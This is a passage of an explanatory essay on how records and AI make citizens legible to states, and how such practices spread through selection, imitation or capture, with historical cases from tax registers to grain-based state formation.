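# Machine-readable citizens and unplanned change in state power

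## What is a machine-readable citizen?

A machine-readable citizen is a person whose records and traces software can link, interpret and act on without a human reading the file. Historians and political scientists have long studied how states come to know the people they tax, serve and police. For most of history, rulers knew little about these people. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes citizens far easier to read, and some writers argue that this will shift power from citizens to institutions even if nobody intends to control anyone.

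This example follows an invented tax office over a few centuries. At first, the office knows a village only through its headman. It sets one sum for the whole village, and the headman, who reports the number of households and the size of the harvest, has a strong incentive to understate both. Some generations later, the office has a register. Surveyors have numbered the fields, and a clerk can look up who owns field 212 without visiting the village or speaking to the headman. Today the office runs software that checks the wages employers report against bank interest and property titles, works out what each person owes, and flags returns that do not fit. A clerk may look at the flagged returns, but nobody looks at the others.

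Real headmen behaved much like this one. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), points out that early modern states taxed communities more than individuals, so local officials gained by understating population and acreage and exaggerating storm damage. In a passage reproduced in Cato Unbound's *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (2010), he adds that local elites deliberately kept their districts opaque to resist intrusion from above. This worked well in seventeenth-century France, where the historian James Collins found that no community paid more than a third of its assessment for the main land tax. The crown covered the gap by forcing loans, selling offices and, at worst, quartering troops on towns. The software stage predates current AI. In *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann wrote that a modern state could tax income at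 source and immediately recall a mass of stored information about everyone.

### Legibility

Scott calls what the tax office gained "legibility". Broadly, legibility is how far a state can observe, record and act on people, property and activity. Scott came to the idea while trying to explain why states always seem hostile to nomads, vagrants and other people who move around. He concluded that settling such people was part of a wider effort to arrange a population so that officials could more easily tax it, conscript it and keep it from rebelling.

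Permanent surnames are a good example because they now seem natural. A tax collector in fourteenth-century England might find that nine men in ten had one of six Christian names. He could not tell one John from another as their neighbours could, so where a man offered no second name, the clerk made one up. When Florence tried to list its subjects and their wealth in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, against a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside, where the tax officials had least reach. Measures also varied from place to place. An eighteenth-century *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 in Precy-sous-Thil, so a minister could hardly compare prices or harvests between provinces.

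None of this confused the people who lived with it. In a later essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott grants that customary names are precise and economical for knowledgeable locals, whereas official names exist to guide a stranger. Legibility therefore always depends on who is reading, and it changes who can manage without the headman's help. A computer program works from records alone, so it needed standard names and numbers even more than the visiting official did, at least until AI systems could handle untidy records.

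A legible record also contains little detail, partly because no office could write down everything about a village. Scott insists that purpose matters too. Officials want a few things (historically taxes, soldiers and order) and have no use for the rest. They also need facts in the same form for every case so that they can add them up and compare them. So a field that supplies a family with wheat, bedding straw, rabbits and mushrooms enters the tax record as a wheat field, and a person with a complicated working life enters the statistics as employed or not employed.

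A thin record can change what it describes. Revolutionary France taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, a sensible proxy for size that assessors could check without going inside. Peasants therefore built houses with as few openings as possible, and by Scott's account their health suffered for more than a century. Courts and offices also act on what is in the record, so a mistaken entry in a land register can harm a family more, and for longer, than a true fact that nobody wrote down.

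Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, doubts that abundant data will cure this thinness, and cites a 2019 Pew survey of Facebook users about the advertising categories the company had assigned them. Of those users, 27 percent felt that the categories misrepresented them, and another 11 percent had no categories. The survey measured whether people recognised themselves in the categories, which is not quite the same as whether the categories worked, since an advertiser or a tax inspector can benefit from a label that the person would reject. Still, software can act on a person's file even when the file misdescribes the person, so "machine-readable" should not imply that the file is accurate.

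### Censuses, cadastres and population registers

States have built their knowledge of people and land mainly from a few kinds of record. A census counts people at one date. The Marquis de Vauban urged Louis XIV in 1686 to hold one every year, so that the king could review the condition of the realm in an hour from his office. A cadastre is an official register of land parcels, their owners and usually their value, often with maps. Officials can use a map to collect tax only when they number each plot and tie the number to an owner who must pay, as in the invented tax office above.

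A population register is a continuously updated list of named residents. The Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, planned something close to one in 1849. He ordered Filipinos to take surnames from a printed catalogue, and local officials were to enter each person in a table with columns for age, occupation, tribute and labour owed, and a column for changes, which superiors would inspect every month. According to Scott, the scheme's forecasters expected it to cost up to 20,000 pesos and return 100,000 or 200,000 pesos a year. In practice, many local officials sent in incomplete lists or none.

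A minister can use a census to learn how many men of military age live in a province, and no longer needs their names for this once the totals exist. A register keeps the names, so a clerk can use it to find a particular man at his current address. Machine-readability builds on the register by using software to join the entries that different offices hold about the same person.

### Deciding and carrying out

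None of this makes a state tyrannical by itself, and Mann's essay helps explain why. He distinguishes two kinds of power that people conflate when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with a Red Queen who can have anyone at hand beheaded, but whose victims are fairly safe once they are out of her sight. Combining the two dimensions gives four types of state, with examples that Mann offers only as approximations.

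| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Assyria, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Legibility increases infrastructural power in both rows of the table. Officials cannot pay a widow's pension or arrest a dissident unless they can find the person, and a list that serves for the pension will also serve for the arrest. Courts, elections and organised opposition determine whether anyone may order the arrest, which is a question of despotic power.

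Mann thought that infrastructural power had grown over the long run while despotic power had gone up and down, so history shows no simple rule that better-informed states become despotic. He even suspected that dictatorships lost some reach because of their despotism. In his judgement, neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. But he did not think the two kinds of power were wholly independent in practice. A state with more reach makes more binding rules, and so is more likely to hold despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal minorities, even in a democracy whose government is weak against dominant groups.

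He also doubted that states can keep such techniques to themselves. Writing began in Mesopotamia as a bookkeeping tool of temple and state officials and long supported empires. Simpler scripts then spread to traders, village priests and small city-states, whose power came to rival that of the empires. A new way of keeping records may therefore strengthen rulers at first and other people later.

### Privacy, opacity and the many actors inside a state

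*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 paper by Alston and Carugati, offers terms for describing the citizen's side. Its definition of legibility, what the state can reliably observe and act upon, is close to the one above. Privacy is the protected sphere within which people act without being fully visible to the state. Opacity is the degree to which people are actually hidden from the state in a given society at a given time. The paper places privacy and legibility at opposite ends of a line, with opacity as the point where a society sits. The extra term is useful because law alone is a poor guide to that point. A country with weak privacy law and widespread encryption may be as opaque as one with strong law and little encryption.

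The paper's claims about legibility and privacy are in some tension. At a given level of technology, more observation of people's payments means less financial privacy, as Alston and Carugati acknowledge. Yet they deny that legibility and privacy are opposing values, because a state that watches its people past a certain threshold loses the trust and cooperation that effective government depends on. Both claims can be true, since a state that observes more does not necessarily govern better. Measuring a state's capacity by the size of its databases ignores this distinction.

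They also warn against treating "the state" as a single actor. A state's actions result from the decisions of legislators, courts, agencies, investigators and prosecutors, whose aims differ and sometimes conflict. A rule that binds one of them may not bind another with access to the same data. Alston and Carugati mention litigation in Oregon alleging that state police let federal immigration authorities query state databases for years, in tension with the state's sanctuary law.

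The problem is much older than databases. In Cato Unbound's *perhaps sometimes* (2010), a reply to Scott, the economist J. Bradford DeLong recalls the emperor Justinian's difficulty with Flavius Apion, a sixth-century landlord whose private enforcers beat tenants who displeased him. Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy. The emperor could not read that countryside, and DeLong sees no sign that the tenants found this liberating.

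Being legible to a distant government can protect people from someone nearer. Before the Revolution, French commoners asked for uniform measures because lords had been enlarging the baskets in which they collected rent. By Scott's figures, a lord who insisted on heaped bushels where custom called for level ones could raise his rents by a quarter. Officials also need lists to establish who is entitled to a vote or a pension, and to run vaccination campaigns. Scott adds that an injured motorist will be glad that the ambulance crew knows the road by one unambiguous number. Over the last half-century, citizens themselves demanded much of the expansion in legibility. As examples, Alston and Carugati list alerts for abducted children, easier tax filing for honest taxpayers, and number-plate readers that help recover stolen cars.

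### Why legibility grows

The dispute is about what drives the growth of legibility and how that growth changes the balance of power between citizens and institutions. Power may move away from citizens without anyone intending it, or identifiable people may take it. Some writers on AI hold a strong form of the first view, called gradual disempowerment. This is the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step, without any sudden seizure of power, as institutions come to need them less. The distinction matters because removing a would-be autocrat ends a plot but does not stop a practice that every office adopts to save money.

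One possible explanation is selection, in which a practice spreads because organisations that have it grow, survive or are imitated more often than those that lack it. Mann makes a very broad version of this argument, observing that societies with states have repeatedly absorbed or eliminated societies without them. His observation is about having a state at all, so separate evidence is needed to show that an agency, vendor or government that reads more data about citizens will outlast one that reads less.

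Local choices might be enough without any such contest. These are decisions people make for ordinary purposes, such as saving money or catching fraud, with no aim of controlling the population. Alston and Carugati describe a balance that shifts as administrative decisions accumulate, "each sensible on its own terms", though no legislature ever voted for the combined result. But unrelated choices could just as easily cancel out, so this account must also explain why they shift the balance in one direction.

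The rival account is capture, in which a person or group deliberately takes or uses state systems to gain or keep power. In May 1941 the statistics office of Amsterdam, then under Nazi occupation, produced a map on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. Officials compiled it from a compulsory registration of Jews, the business registry and the city's unusually thorough population register. The map and the lists behind it guided the round-ups, and the occupiers deported some 65,000 people. Scott observes that the Dutch authorities' records gave the Nazi authorities the means to carry out their purpose. The Nazis' intent is beyond doubt, but it explains why the population register was used, not why it existed. Anyone arguing for capture has to show whether they are explaining how a system was used or why it existed.

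## How can institutions change when nobody chooses the change?

An explanation without a plotter has to meet the same standard. The economist Armen Alchian gave a well-known one for firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that markets can favour efficient behaviour even if business owners cannot foresee which behaviour will be efficient. Profitable firms survive and the others close, whatever their owners were thinking, so the survivors look as though someone had chosen well.

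Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road, and an observer might think they chose it wisely. If the petrol moves to a different road, travellers stranded there start up again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed course.

In his more practical example, wages rise and every employer truthfully reports making no change to the workforce. Firms that already used less labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average amount of labour per machine falls, although no firm has changed its own. A survey of employers' decisions would miss this change, and interviews with officials might also fail to reveal why a way of keeping records has become common.

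### What selection requires

Selection requires that agencies differ in some practice, that the difference affects how well they do, and that the practice lasts or spreads to other agencies. If every agency already matches its records against those of other offices, there is no variation left. If matching doesn't affect an agency's budget or survival, only chance or other causes will change how common it is. And if each new director scraps what the last one built, any advantage it gave the agency is lost.

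A practice can spread because others imitate it or because groups that lack it fail. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates both routes with fishing groups. A group can see a radio antenna on a neighbour's boat and buy one. Good bookkeeping is hidden from neighbours, but it may still become common if groups without it tend to fold. Government record systems are partly visible. A ministry will usually announce how much money a new system recovered, while its wrongful accusations may take years to become known. Imitation could therefore spread a system whose harm outweighs its savings.

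Scholars disagree about whether people copy practices faithfully enough for selection to work. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* summarises the doubts of the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues from ethnographic studies that people learn from many neighbours and from their surroundings at once, and seldom copy any one person closely. A skill learned this way has no clear parent, so it has no line of descent along which a better version could multiply. The objection has less force against software, because a vendor can install identical copies of a matching program in forty agencies, though each agency may use it differently.

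Even where selection works, the survivors don't have to be good by any absolute standard. Alchian compares success to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. A matching system that wrongly flags many people can spread if agencies without it do even worse.

Long survival may also be luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. So the age of a government register is weak evidence of its usefulness unless we know how many similar registers governments started and dropped.

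Moving from firms to government raises a more basic difficulty. Alchian's criterion for selection is profit, and a tax office makes none. A legislature sets the office's budget and may increase it because the office works well or because it is failing. Selection is therefore probably weaker and less consistent among public bodies than among firms.

### Copying under uncertainty

Alchian gave imitation a large role in his theory. Managers who cannot tell what works look for what successful firms have in common and copy it. Copying also protects them, because people forgive managers who fail by following convention more readily than those whose experiments fail. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection. Some innovation is accidental, since a firm that copies a rival badly may hit on something better.

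DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue in *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields*, first published in 1983, that the force making organisations more bureaucratic had moved from market competition to the state and the professions. They examine "isomorphism", the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, the idea came partly from Powell seeing colourfully dressed students rush into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes.

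DiMaggio and Powell describe coercive, mimetic and normative processes. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy, as when a finance ministry pays only for benefit systems that share data. Mimetic change is a response to uncertainty, so a benefits office that does not know how much fraud it faces might copy the methods of a well-regarded office. Normative pressure comes from professions. Auditors trained in the same methods will expect the same controls wherever they work.

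A practice can spread this way without succeeding. DiMaggio and Powell, quoted in the blog post *The Iron Cage Revisited*, observe that organisations model themselves on others they perceive as more legitimate or successful. Alchian's unprofitable firms eventually close, however impressive they look, but a public agency can go on attracting imitators for a long time even if the practice fails.

### The Price equation

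A practice can therefore become more common because agencies that have it grow faster, or because other agencies take it up. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that makes it possible to measure the two contributions separately:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Let z be 1 for an agency that matches records automatically and 0 for one that does not. Let w be the factor by which the agency's budget grows in a year, so that 1.1 means growth of 10 percent. A bar marks an average. If all agencies start with equal budgets, z̄ is the share of total spending by agencies that match records automatically, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over the year.

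The growth term is Cov(w, z)/w̄. The covariance is positive when matching agencies grow faster than the others, zero when they grow at the same rate, and negative when they grow more slowly. Dividing by average growth, w̄, adjusts for the change in total spending.

The switching term is E(wΔz)/w̄. Δz is an agency's own change of practice, which is 1 if the agency adopts matching, −1 if it abandons it and 0 if it does neither. E is the average over all agencies, and w gives more weight to a switch by an agency whose budget is expanding.

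In a hypothetical group of 100 agencies with equal budgets, 20 match records. Over a year, their budgets grow by 10 percent while the other 80 stay flat, so the average growth factor is 1.02. The covariance is the average of w times z, which is 0.22, minus the product of their averages, which is 1.02 × 0.20 = 0.204. The result is 0.016, and dividing it by 1.02 still gives about 0.016. Selection through unequal growth has therefore raised the matching agencies' share of total spending from 20 percent to 21.6 percent. A direct calculation gives the same share, since these agencies now spend 22 units out of 102.

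Now suppose that 5 percent of the other agencies, or four of the 80, also adopt matching that year.

| | Calculation | Effect on the share |
|---|---|---|
| Growth term | 0.016 ÷ 1.02 | +1.6 percentage points |
| Switching term | 0.040 ÷ 1.02 | +3.9 percentage points |
| Both | 0.056 ÷ 1.02 | From 20 to 25.5 percent |

Adoption decisions have raised matching agencies' share of spending about 2.5 times as much as unequal growth has. If the same rates held every year, growth alone would take 15 years to bring matching agencies above half of all spending, adoption alone would take ten, and the two together would take six. These rates are invented, but a growth lead of 10 percent a year would be large for a public agency, so the growth term may well be even smaller in real governments.

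The switching term includes choices, since four directors had to approve a new system, but none of them need have intended to control anyone. One may have wanted to reduce overpayments and another to satisfy an auditor. A third may have copied a neighbouring office, and the fourth may have had a vendor that stopped supporting the old software. The arithmetic would be the same if all four had wanted to spy on the opposition, so the equation cannot distinguish local choice from capture.

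It also allows some choice about what counts as selection. Selection in the broad sense includes imitation, but the calculation above puts imitation in the switching term, along with every other reason for adopting. One could instead treat each new adopter as the "offspring" of the agency it copied, which would move imitation into the growth term. A claim that selection caused most of the change, or hardly any of it, is therefore unclear unless its author states which convention it uses.

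A positive growth term also doesn't show that matching caused the growth. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies a version of the equation to companies that use AI, and chose it partly because it uses only covariances and requires no causal assumptions. A ministry in favour with the government might receive both a larger budget and new software. The growth term would then be positive even if the software had saved nothing.

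Harré's version also covers selection inside organisations. It adds the covariance between groups to the average covariance within them, so a company can change because some of its teams expand at the expense of others. The simple form he gives has no term for people who just change their habits, so it suits turnover better than persuasion.

### States, agencies, vendors, programmes and careers

The same reasoning applies to anything that can grow, fail or attract imitators. For machine-readable records, selection could act on at least the following levels. The intervals show roughly how long success or failure takes to become apparent.

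| Level | What success means | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|
| States | Surviving, or gaining land and subjects | Generations to centuries |
| Agencies | Larger budgets and wider duties | Yearly budgets, but few closures |
| Vendors | Winning and renewing contracts | A few years |
| Programmes | Moving from a pilot to permanent funding | One to a few years |
| Careers | Promotion or a better job elsewhere | A few years |

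Selection between whole societies is the slowest kind of unplanned institutional change. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated its speed from accounts of warfare in highland New Guinea before colonial contact. Richerson and Boyd report in *The Evolution of Human Ultra-sociality* (1997) that in five populations between 1.6 and 31.3 percent of groups became extinct per generation, and that the long-run rate for the area was probably between 10 and 20 percent. New groups formed when large, successful groups split, which helped preserve the differences between groups that selection depends on. Richerson and Boyd calculate that at these rates a rare but advantageous institution would take about a thousand years to become common.

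Extinction here seldom meant that everyone died. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that most members of a defeated clan fled and joined other groups, so the clan's way of organising people disappeared. They acknowledge that the New Guinea accounts contain little information about which customs the fighting favoured. The thousand-year figure is therefore calculated from extinction rates, not from observations of a particular institution spreading.

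Conquest can work much faster when one custom brings a large military advantage. Richerson and colleagues cite the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. Nuer bridewealth customs helped hold together larger tribal systems, which could send larger forces into disputes. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense and absorbed many of them.

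Speed also depends on the size of the competing units. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* cites figures from the 1995 study showing that the Mae Enga of New Guinea lost 18 percent of their clans in each 25-year generation. Yet the island still has more than a thousand languages, so Turchin infers that whole language groups rarely destroyed one another. The rugged terrain kept the fighting local. Similarly, software vendors may compete fiercely for government contracts without putting any state at risk.

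Early modern Europe offers a closer parallel to modern government. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly counted some 500 more or less independent political units there in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. In his account, rulers built treasuries and tax offices to get the money and soldiers they needed to win wars. The modern state grew as a by-product of these preparations, without rulers setting out to design it. Rulers who could not raise enough money and soldiers risked losing their territory to neighbours who could.

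The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt argued in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994) that war only partly explains the rise of the territorial state. The Hanseatic League of trading towns and the Italian city-states were rich and lasted for centuries. But a territorial king was better placed than a league to standardise weights, measures and coinage, and to hold towns to agreements made with foreigners. Territorial rulers also preferred to deal with one another, and elites elsewhere copied the territorial state or transferred their allegiance to it. In Spruyt's account, better legibility helped the territorial state largely through trade, recognition and imitation.

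Tanisha Fazal shows in *State Death* (2007) that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that states have rarely disappeared since 1945. She attributes much of this decline to a norm against conquest. She also found that states between two rivals had been especially vulnerable. A state's death because of its location provides little evidence about the value of good records, and many such deaths would weaken the covariance between record-keeping and survival.

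If most governments adopt a practice within twenty years, the destruction of states that lacked it cannot be the reason, because it happens too slowly. Imitation between governments and competition among vendors, programmes and officials are both fast enough. This greatly weakens the broadest version of the argument, that states with machine-readable citizens outlive those without them.

Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, gives further reason to look at deliberate decisions. He accepts that larger and better-organised societies have displaced others throughout history, such as in the rise of nation states, but he doubts that people blindly copy the customs around them. In economic games, players who could learn from others tended to copy whoever earned most, which often reduced cooperation because the highest earners were the most selfish. Smith concludes that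 people assess and design institutions for self-interested reasons where they can. On this evidence, deliberate choice explains a good part of the institutional change that might look unplanned.

The games also show how success at one level can cause damage at another. An official might win promotion by launching a matching system, then leave before its errors harm the agency. Selection among careers would then favour such systems even while selection among agencies worked against them. Promotions happen more often than agency closures, so selection among careers might well determine whether these systems spread.

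### Does a useful effect explain a practice?

Even if record matching helps governments control people, that alone doesn't explain why governments have it. The social theorist Jon Elster criticized this kind of inference in a debate about Marxism in the early 1980s. Some Marxists explained institutions by how they served a ruling class, arguing for example that schools exist because they produce obedient workers. Elster objected that an effect comes after its cause. A benefit can help to explain a practice only if some feedback mechanism links the benefit to the practice's survival or spread.

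In biology, natural selection links an organ's usefulness to its spread, because animals with a useful organ leave more offspring that also have it. Elster saw little in society that worked this way, and thought Marxists should explain institutions through people's choices, with the help of game theory.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose defence of Marx's theory of history Elster was criticising, believed that a functional explanation could be justified before anyone knew the mechanism. He proposed laws of the form "if (if A, then B), then A". For record matching, the law would be that whenever matching would strengthen a state, the state comes to have it. Researchers could test this law against cases. If states regularly adopted matching where it would strengthen them and not elsewhere, that effect would help to explain the adoption, even if the steps in between remained unknown.

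AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a reader's summary of a chapter that argues against Cohen, raises the possibility that a third factor causes such a pattern. A well-trained civil service, for instance, might help a country benefit from record matching and also make matching easy to introduce. Matching would then appear in just the places where it strengthens the state, even though nobody adopted it for that reason and no feedback sustained it.

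Elster's demand for mechanisms can still help defenders of functional explanation, which he was attacking. Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that an insistence on mechanisms is a better basis for vindicating functional explanation than Cohen's laws. A defender of selection should therefore accept the demand and describe the feedback. With record matching, for example, an agency might recover overpayments and report the savings, and the finance ministry might reward it with a larger budget. The agency would then extend the system, and other agencies would copy it. Budgets, evaluations and contracts would show whether each step happened.

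In this loop, matching continues because of the savings it produces. It may also make it harder for tenants to organise or for protesters to stay anonymous. That effect may matter far more to them than the savings, but it does not explain why matching spread. This is consistent with the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which requires only that power moves as a side effect.

The loop can also change if ministers notice that matching helps them against their critics and begin to reward agencies for this. Control of citizens then helps sustain the system. Because ministers are now choosing that effect, the explanation shifts from selection towards capture.

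### How to tell the explanations apart

The three accounts lead one to expect different things, at least in clear cases.

| Evidence | Selection | Local choice | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Adopters outgrow similar agencies | Adopters need not grow faster | Loyal agencies grow |
| Timing | After visible success elsewhere | After a deficit, a fraud case or a fall in price | After a threat to the rulers |
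| Spread | Under governments with different aims | Wherever agencies face similar problems and prices | Mainly where rulers feel insecure |
| Change of government | The practice survives | It survives while it seems worth the cost | Its targets change with the rulers |
| People affected | Whoever brings in savings or credit | Whoever the original problem concerns | Opponents above all |
| Overseers | No special reason to remove them | Agencies may cut corners | Rulers remove or bypass them |

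The growth test needs to compare adopters with agencies that were similar before the adoption, because agencies that were already expanding can most easily afford new systems. Even if adopters clearly grew more, selection and local choice would be hard to separate, since a sensible director may adopt a system because it helped another agency grow. Failures are more informative. If agencies drop a system once it stops saving money, local choice explains the change. If they keep it and then lose budget and duties to other agencies, the case for selection is stronger.

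A system that survives a change of government may still be captured, because a party that complained about surveillance in opposition may find the system useful in office. The evidence against capture is stronger if governments with opposed aims keep using the system for the same routine purpose, with the same limits, and gain no obvious advantage over their rivals.

A system that checks benefit claims will mostly flag people who claim benefits, who may be poorer than average or belong disproportionately to one minority. It can therefore do these groups serious harm even if nobody planned to target them. Better evidence of capture would be officials pursuing known opponents more often than other people with similar records. The removal of overseers calls for a similar comparison, since a government that is short of money may cut inspectors along with everyone else. Saving money is a much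 less plausible explanation if the government dismisses only the inspectors who were investigating the system.

Stated motives are limited evidence of whether anyone planned a change. An official can sincerely want to reduce fraud while selection determines which anti-fraud systems last, and someone who plans to use a system against opponents also has good reason to say it is for fighting fraud. Dates are often more useful. Researchers should apply the tests to the creation of a system and again to each major change in its use, because these may have different causes, as they did with Amsterdam's population register.

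## What happened when harvests, silver and land became easier for rulers to see?

Rulers have sometimes seen their subjects' wealth more clearly because of choices other people made for their own reasons. Farmers planted crops that would feed them, and silver refiners used the most profitable method. Land surveys were different because somebody had to order them. Research on these changes helps show whether rulers who see more also gain power, and whether anyone intended that result.

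### Grain and the first states

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue in *The Origin of the State* that the kind of crop mattered more than the amount of food in the rise of the first states. The usual explanation is that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus fed rulers, soldiers and officials. Cereals ripen together, so farmers have to harvest them quickly and store them for the rest of the year. A tax collector who arrives after the harvest can see the grain and carry off a share that will keep for months. Cassava, a starchy root, can stay in the ground all year and rots soon after harvest. Roots and tubers are also about 70 percent water, which makes them heavy to move.

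Mayshar and colleagues call the ease of taking a crop its "appropriability". This is not quite the same as how easy the crop is to see, because a collector might see a heap of cassava and still be unable to get it to the capital before it rots.

They also doubt that higher yields would have left a surplus. Before industry, populations tended to grow until they ate any extra food. A tax could create a surplus where none existed. If a collector takes grain from farmers who have none to spare, the farming population shrinks. Each remaining farmer then has more land and produces more, until the smaller population can feed both itself and the collector.

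Stored grain attracts bandits too. In the paper's formal model, farmers divide their land between cereals and tubers, and nobody can steal or tax the tubers. A state can exist only if its tax on cereals covers the cost of keeping bandits away, so cereals must be sufficiently more productive than tubers. Farmers in the model do better under a selfish ruler than under bandits, because the ruler can commit to a lower rate and stops hiring collectors once another one would bring in less than the wage.

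### Testing the effect of grain

The main test uses the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of more than 1,200 societies that observers described mostly between 1800 and 1950. It ranks political organisation on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that mainly grew cereals ranked 0.7 levels higher on average. This comparison proves little by itself, because rulers may have made their subjects grow grain.

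Mayshar and colleagues therefore needed a variable that affects which crop people grow but that rulers cannot change. Economists call such a variable an instrument. They took estimates from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization of how many calories per hectare each crop could yield in a given climate, with only rain for water and few other inputs, and subtracted the yield of the best root or tuber from that of the best cereal. The method works only if this cereal advantage affects political organisation through the choice of crop and in no other way.

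Where the cereal advantage was one standard deviation higher, societies were 20.9 percentage points more likely to depend mainly on cereals. They also ranked 0.244 levels higher, according to Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2020), in *The Origin of the State*, an earlier draft of the same paper. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the estimated effect of growing cereals:

0.244 ÷ 0.209 ≈ 1.17 levels

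This is a little more than the step from a large chiefdom to a state. Land productivity, measured by the highest-yielding crop, also went with a higher rank when the researchers considered it alone. Once they included cereals and compared societies within the same continent, the estimate for land productivity fell to about −0.04 levels, which is indistinguishable from zero. The surplus theory predicts a clear positive effect. But land that is good for cereals is mostly good land in general, and the two measures have a correlation of nearly 0.8, so the researchers have to separate their effects using the places where they differ.

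There is much less direct evidence about taxes. A greater cereal advantage was associated with heavier taxation, but the necessary data existed for only 56 societies, and the link was no longer statistically significant in one version of the analysis that accounted for differences between continents.

The Atlas describes societies that lived thousands of years after farming began, so Mayshar and colleagues also looked at ancient cities. They used the wild relatives of modern crops to judge what people could have domesticated in each place. Where cereals were the only crops with wild relatives, 21 percent of the squares on their map contained a city founded before AD 400, compared with 1.3 percent of all other squares.

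Their most ambitious test uses the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Before then, the Americas had only one of the study's 11 cereals, maize, but three of its four roots and tubers: cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes. The Old World had the other ten cereals and yams. The exchange therefore changed the advantage of cereals over roots and tubers almost everywhere, by different amounts and for reasons unrelated to local politics.

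The researchers followed the territories of 151 present-day countries at fifty-year intervals from 1000 to 1950, leaving out the first half of the sixteenth century. They scored each territory's government from 0 (no authority above the tribe) to 1 (a state). A one-standard-deviation increase in the cereal advantage raised the score by 0.19, and land productivity again had no significant effect. Before 1500, scores in the territories that would later gain most were not already changing differently from scores elsewhere.

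However, most of the effect appears in the sixteenth century, and Mayshar and colleagues note that farmers in Europe and Africa adopted American crops only in the seventeenth. European conquest of the Americas fits the earlier date better. Leaving out periods of colonial rule reduces the estimate by about a third, although it remains statistically significant. This does not remove the legacy of conquest, because a country such as Argentina returns to the sample after independence with a state that colonists had built.

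### What the replication found

Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reran the central analysis of the Ethnographic Atlas in *The Origin of the State*, a replication with the same main title as the original paper. They obtained almost exactly the published numbers from the original data and code, but support for the cereal explanation often weakened when they tried other reasonable ways of doing the analysis.

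One change was to include both cereals and land productivity without allowing for continents. The p-value for cereals was then 0.215, meaning that a result at least this strong would turn up about one time in five if cereals had no effect. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05. The 2020 draft reported a similarly uncertain estimate, but the published main table included both variables only with the allowance for continents. Even with that allowance, the replication's p-value was 0.056. When Cook and colleagues moved the most extreme 3 percent of values for the cereal advantage closer to the rest, the estimate halved and the p-value rose to 0.191.

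Cook and colleagues also separated farming societies from those that did not farm. Among the farmers, greater reliance on agriculture went with more complex government whether people grew cereals or tubers, which is closer to the older theory. In one version of the analysis that accounted for climate, land productivity predicted political organisation and cereals did not. They did not re-examine the ancient cities or the Columbian Exchange, so their results weaken one part of the case without settling the rest.

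In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) placed 868 cultures from the same Atlas on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated the order in which practices appeared along its branches. In their model, the rate at which states arose was zero where grain was not the main crop and small but positive where it was. Intensive farming, which uses irrigation or fertiliser to get more from the same land, seemed to be at least as much a result of states as a cause of them.

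Scott claimed in a later book that no state in recorded history was built on cassava, yams or similar crops, but Opie and Atkinson's data contain exceptions. Of 90 states, 14 had a main crop other than grain, and ten of those relied mainly on a root or tuber. Most of the 14 were in tropical Africa, and within the large Atlantic–Congo language family Opie and Atkinson found no link between grain and statehood. Their tax data covered only 83 societies. *The Origins of States*, a discussion of work by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, reports a more general disagreement. Schönholzer and François argue that crop type did not determine where states arose, and that states formed faster in rich environments that people could not easily leave.

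Grain probably did make states more likely in many regions, but taxation may not be the reason. Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics do not identify the mechanism. Large granaries are cheaper to build per sack, so villagers may have stored grain together and needed someone to manage it. Grain is also easy to transport, and traders may have wanted a ruler who could enforce agreements. Anyone who conquered grain farmers could also take their harvests every year.

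### Silver and mercury in colonial Mexico

Garfias and Sellars (2021), in *Fiscal Legibility and State Development*, study a change more directly related to information. After conquering Mexico, the Spanish Crown granted many areas to *encomenderos*, local elites who could take tribute and labour from the inhabitants. In return, they kept order, promoted conversion to Christianity and collected revenue for the Crown. They usually held their grants for life and had their own armed forces.

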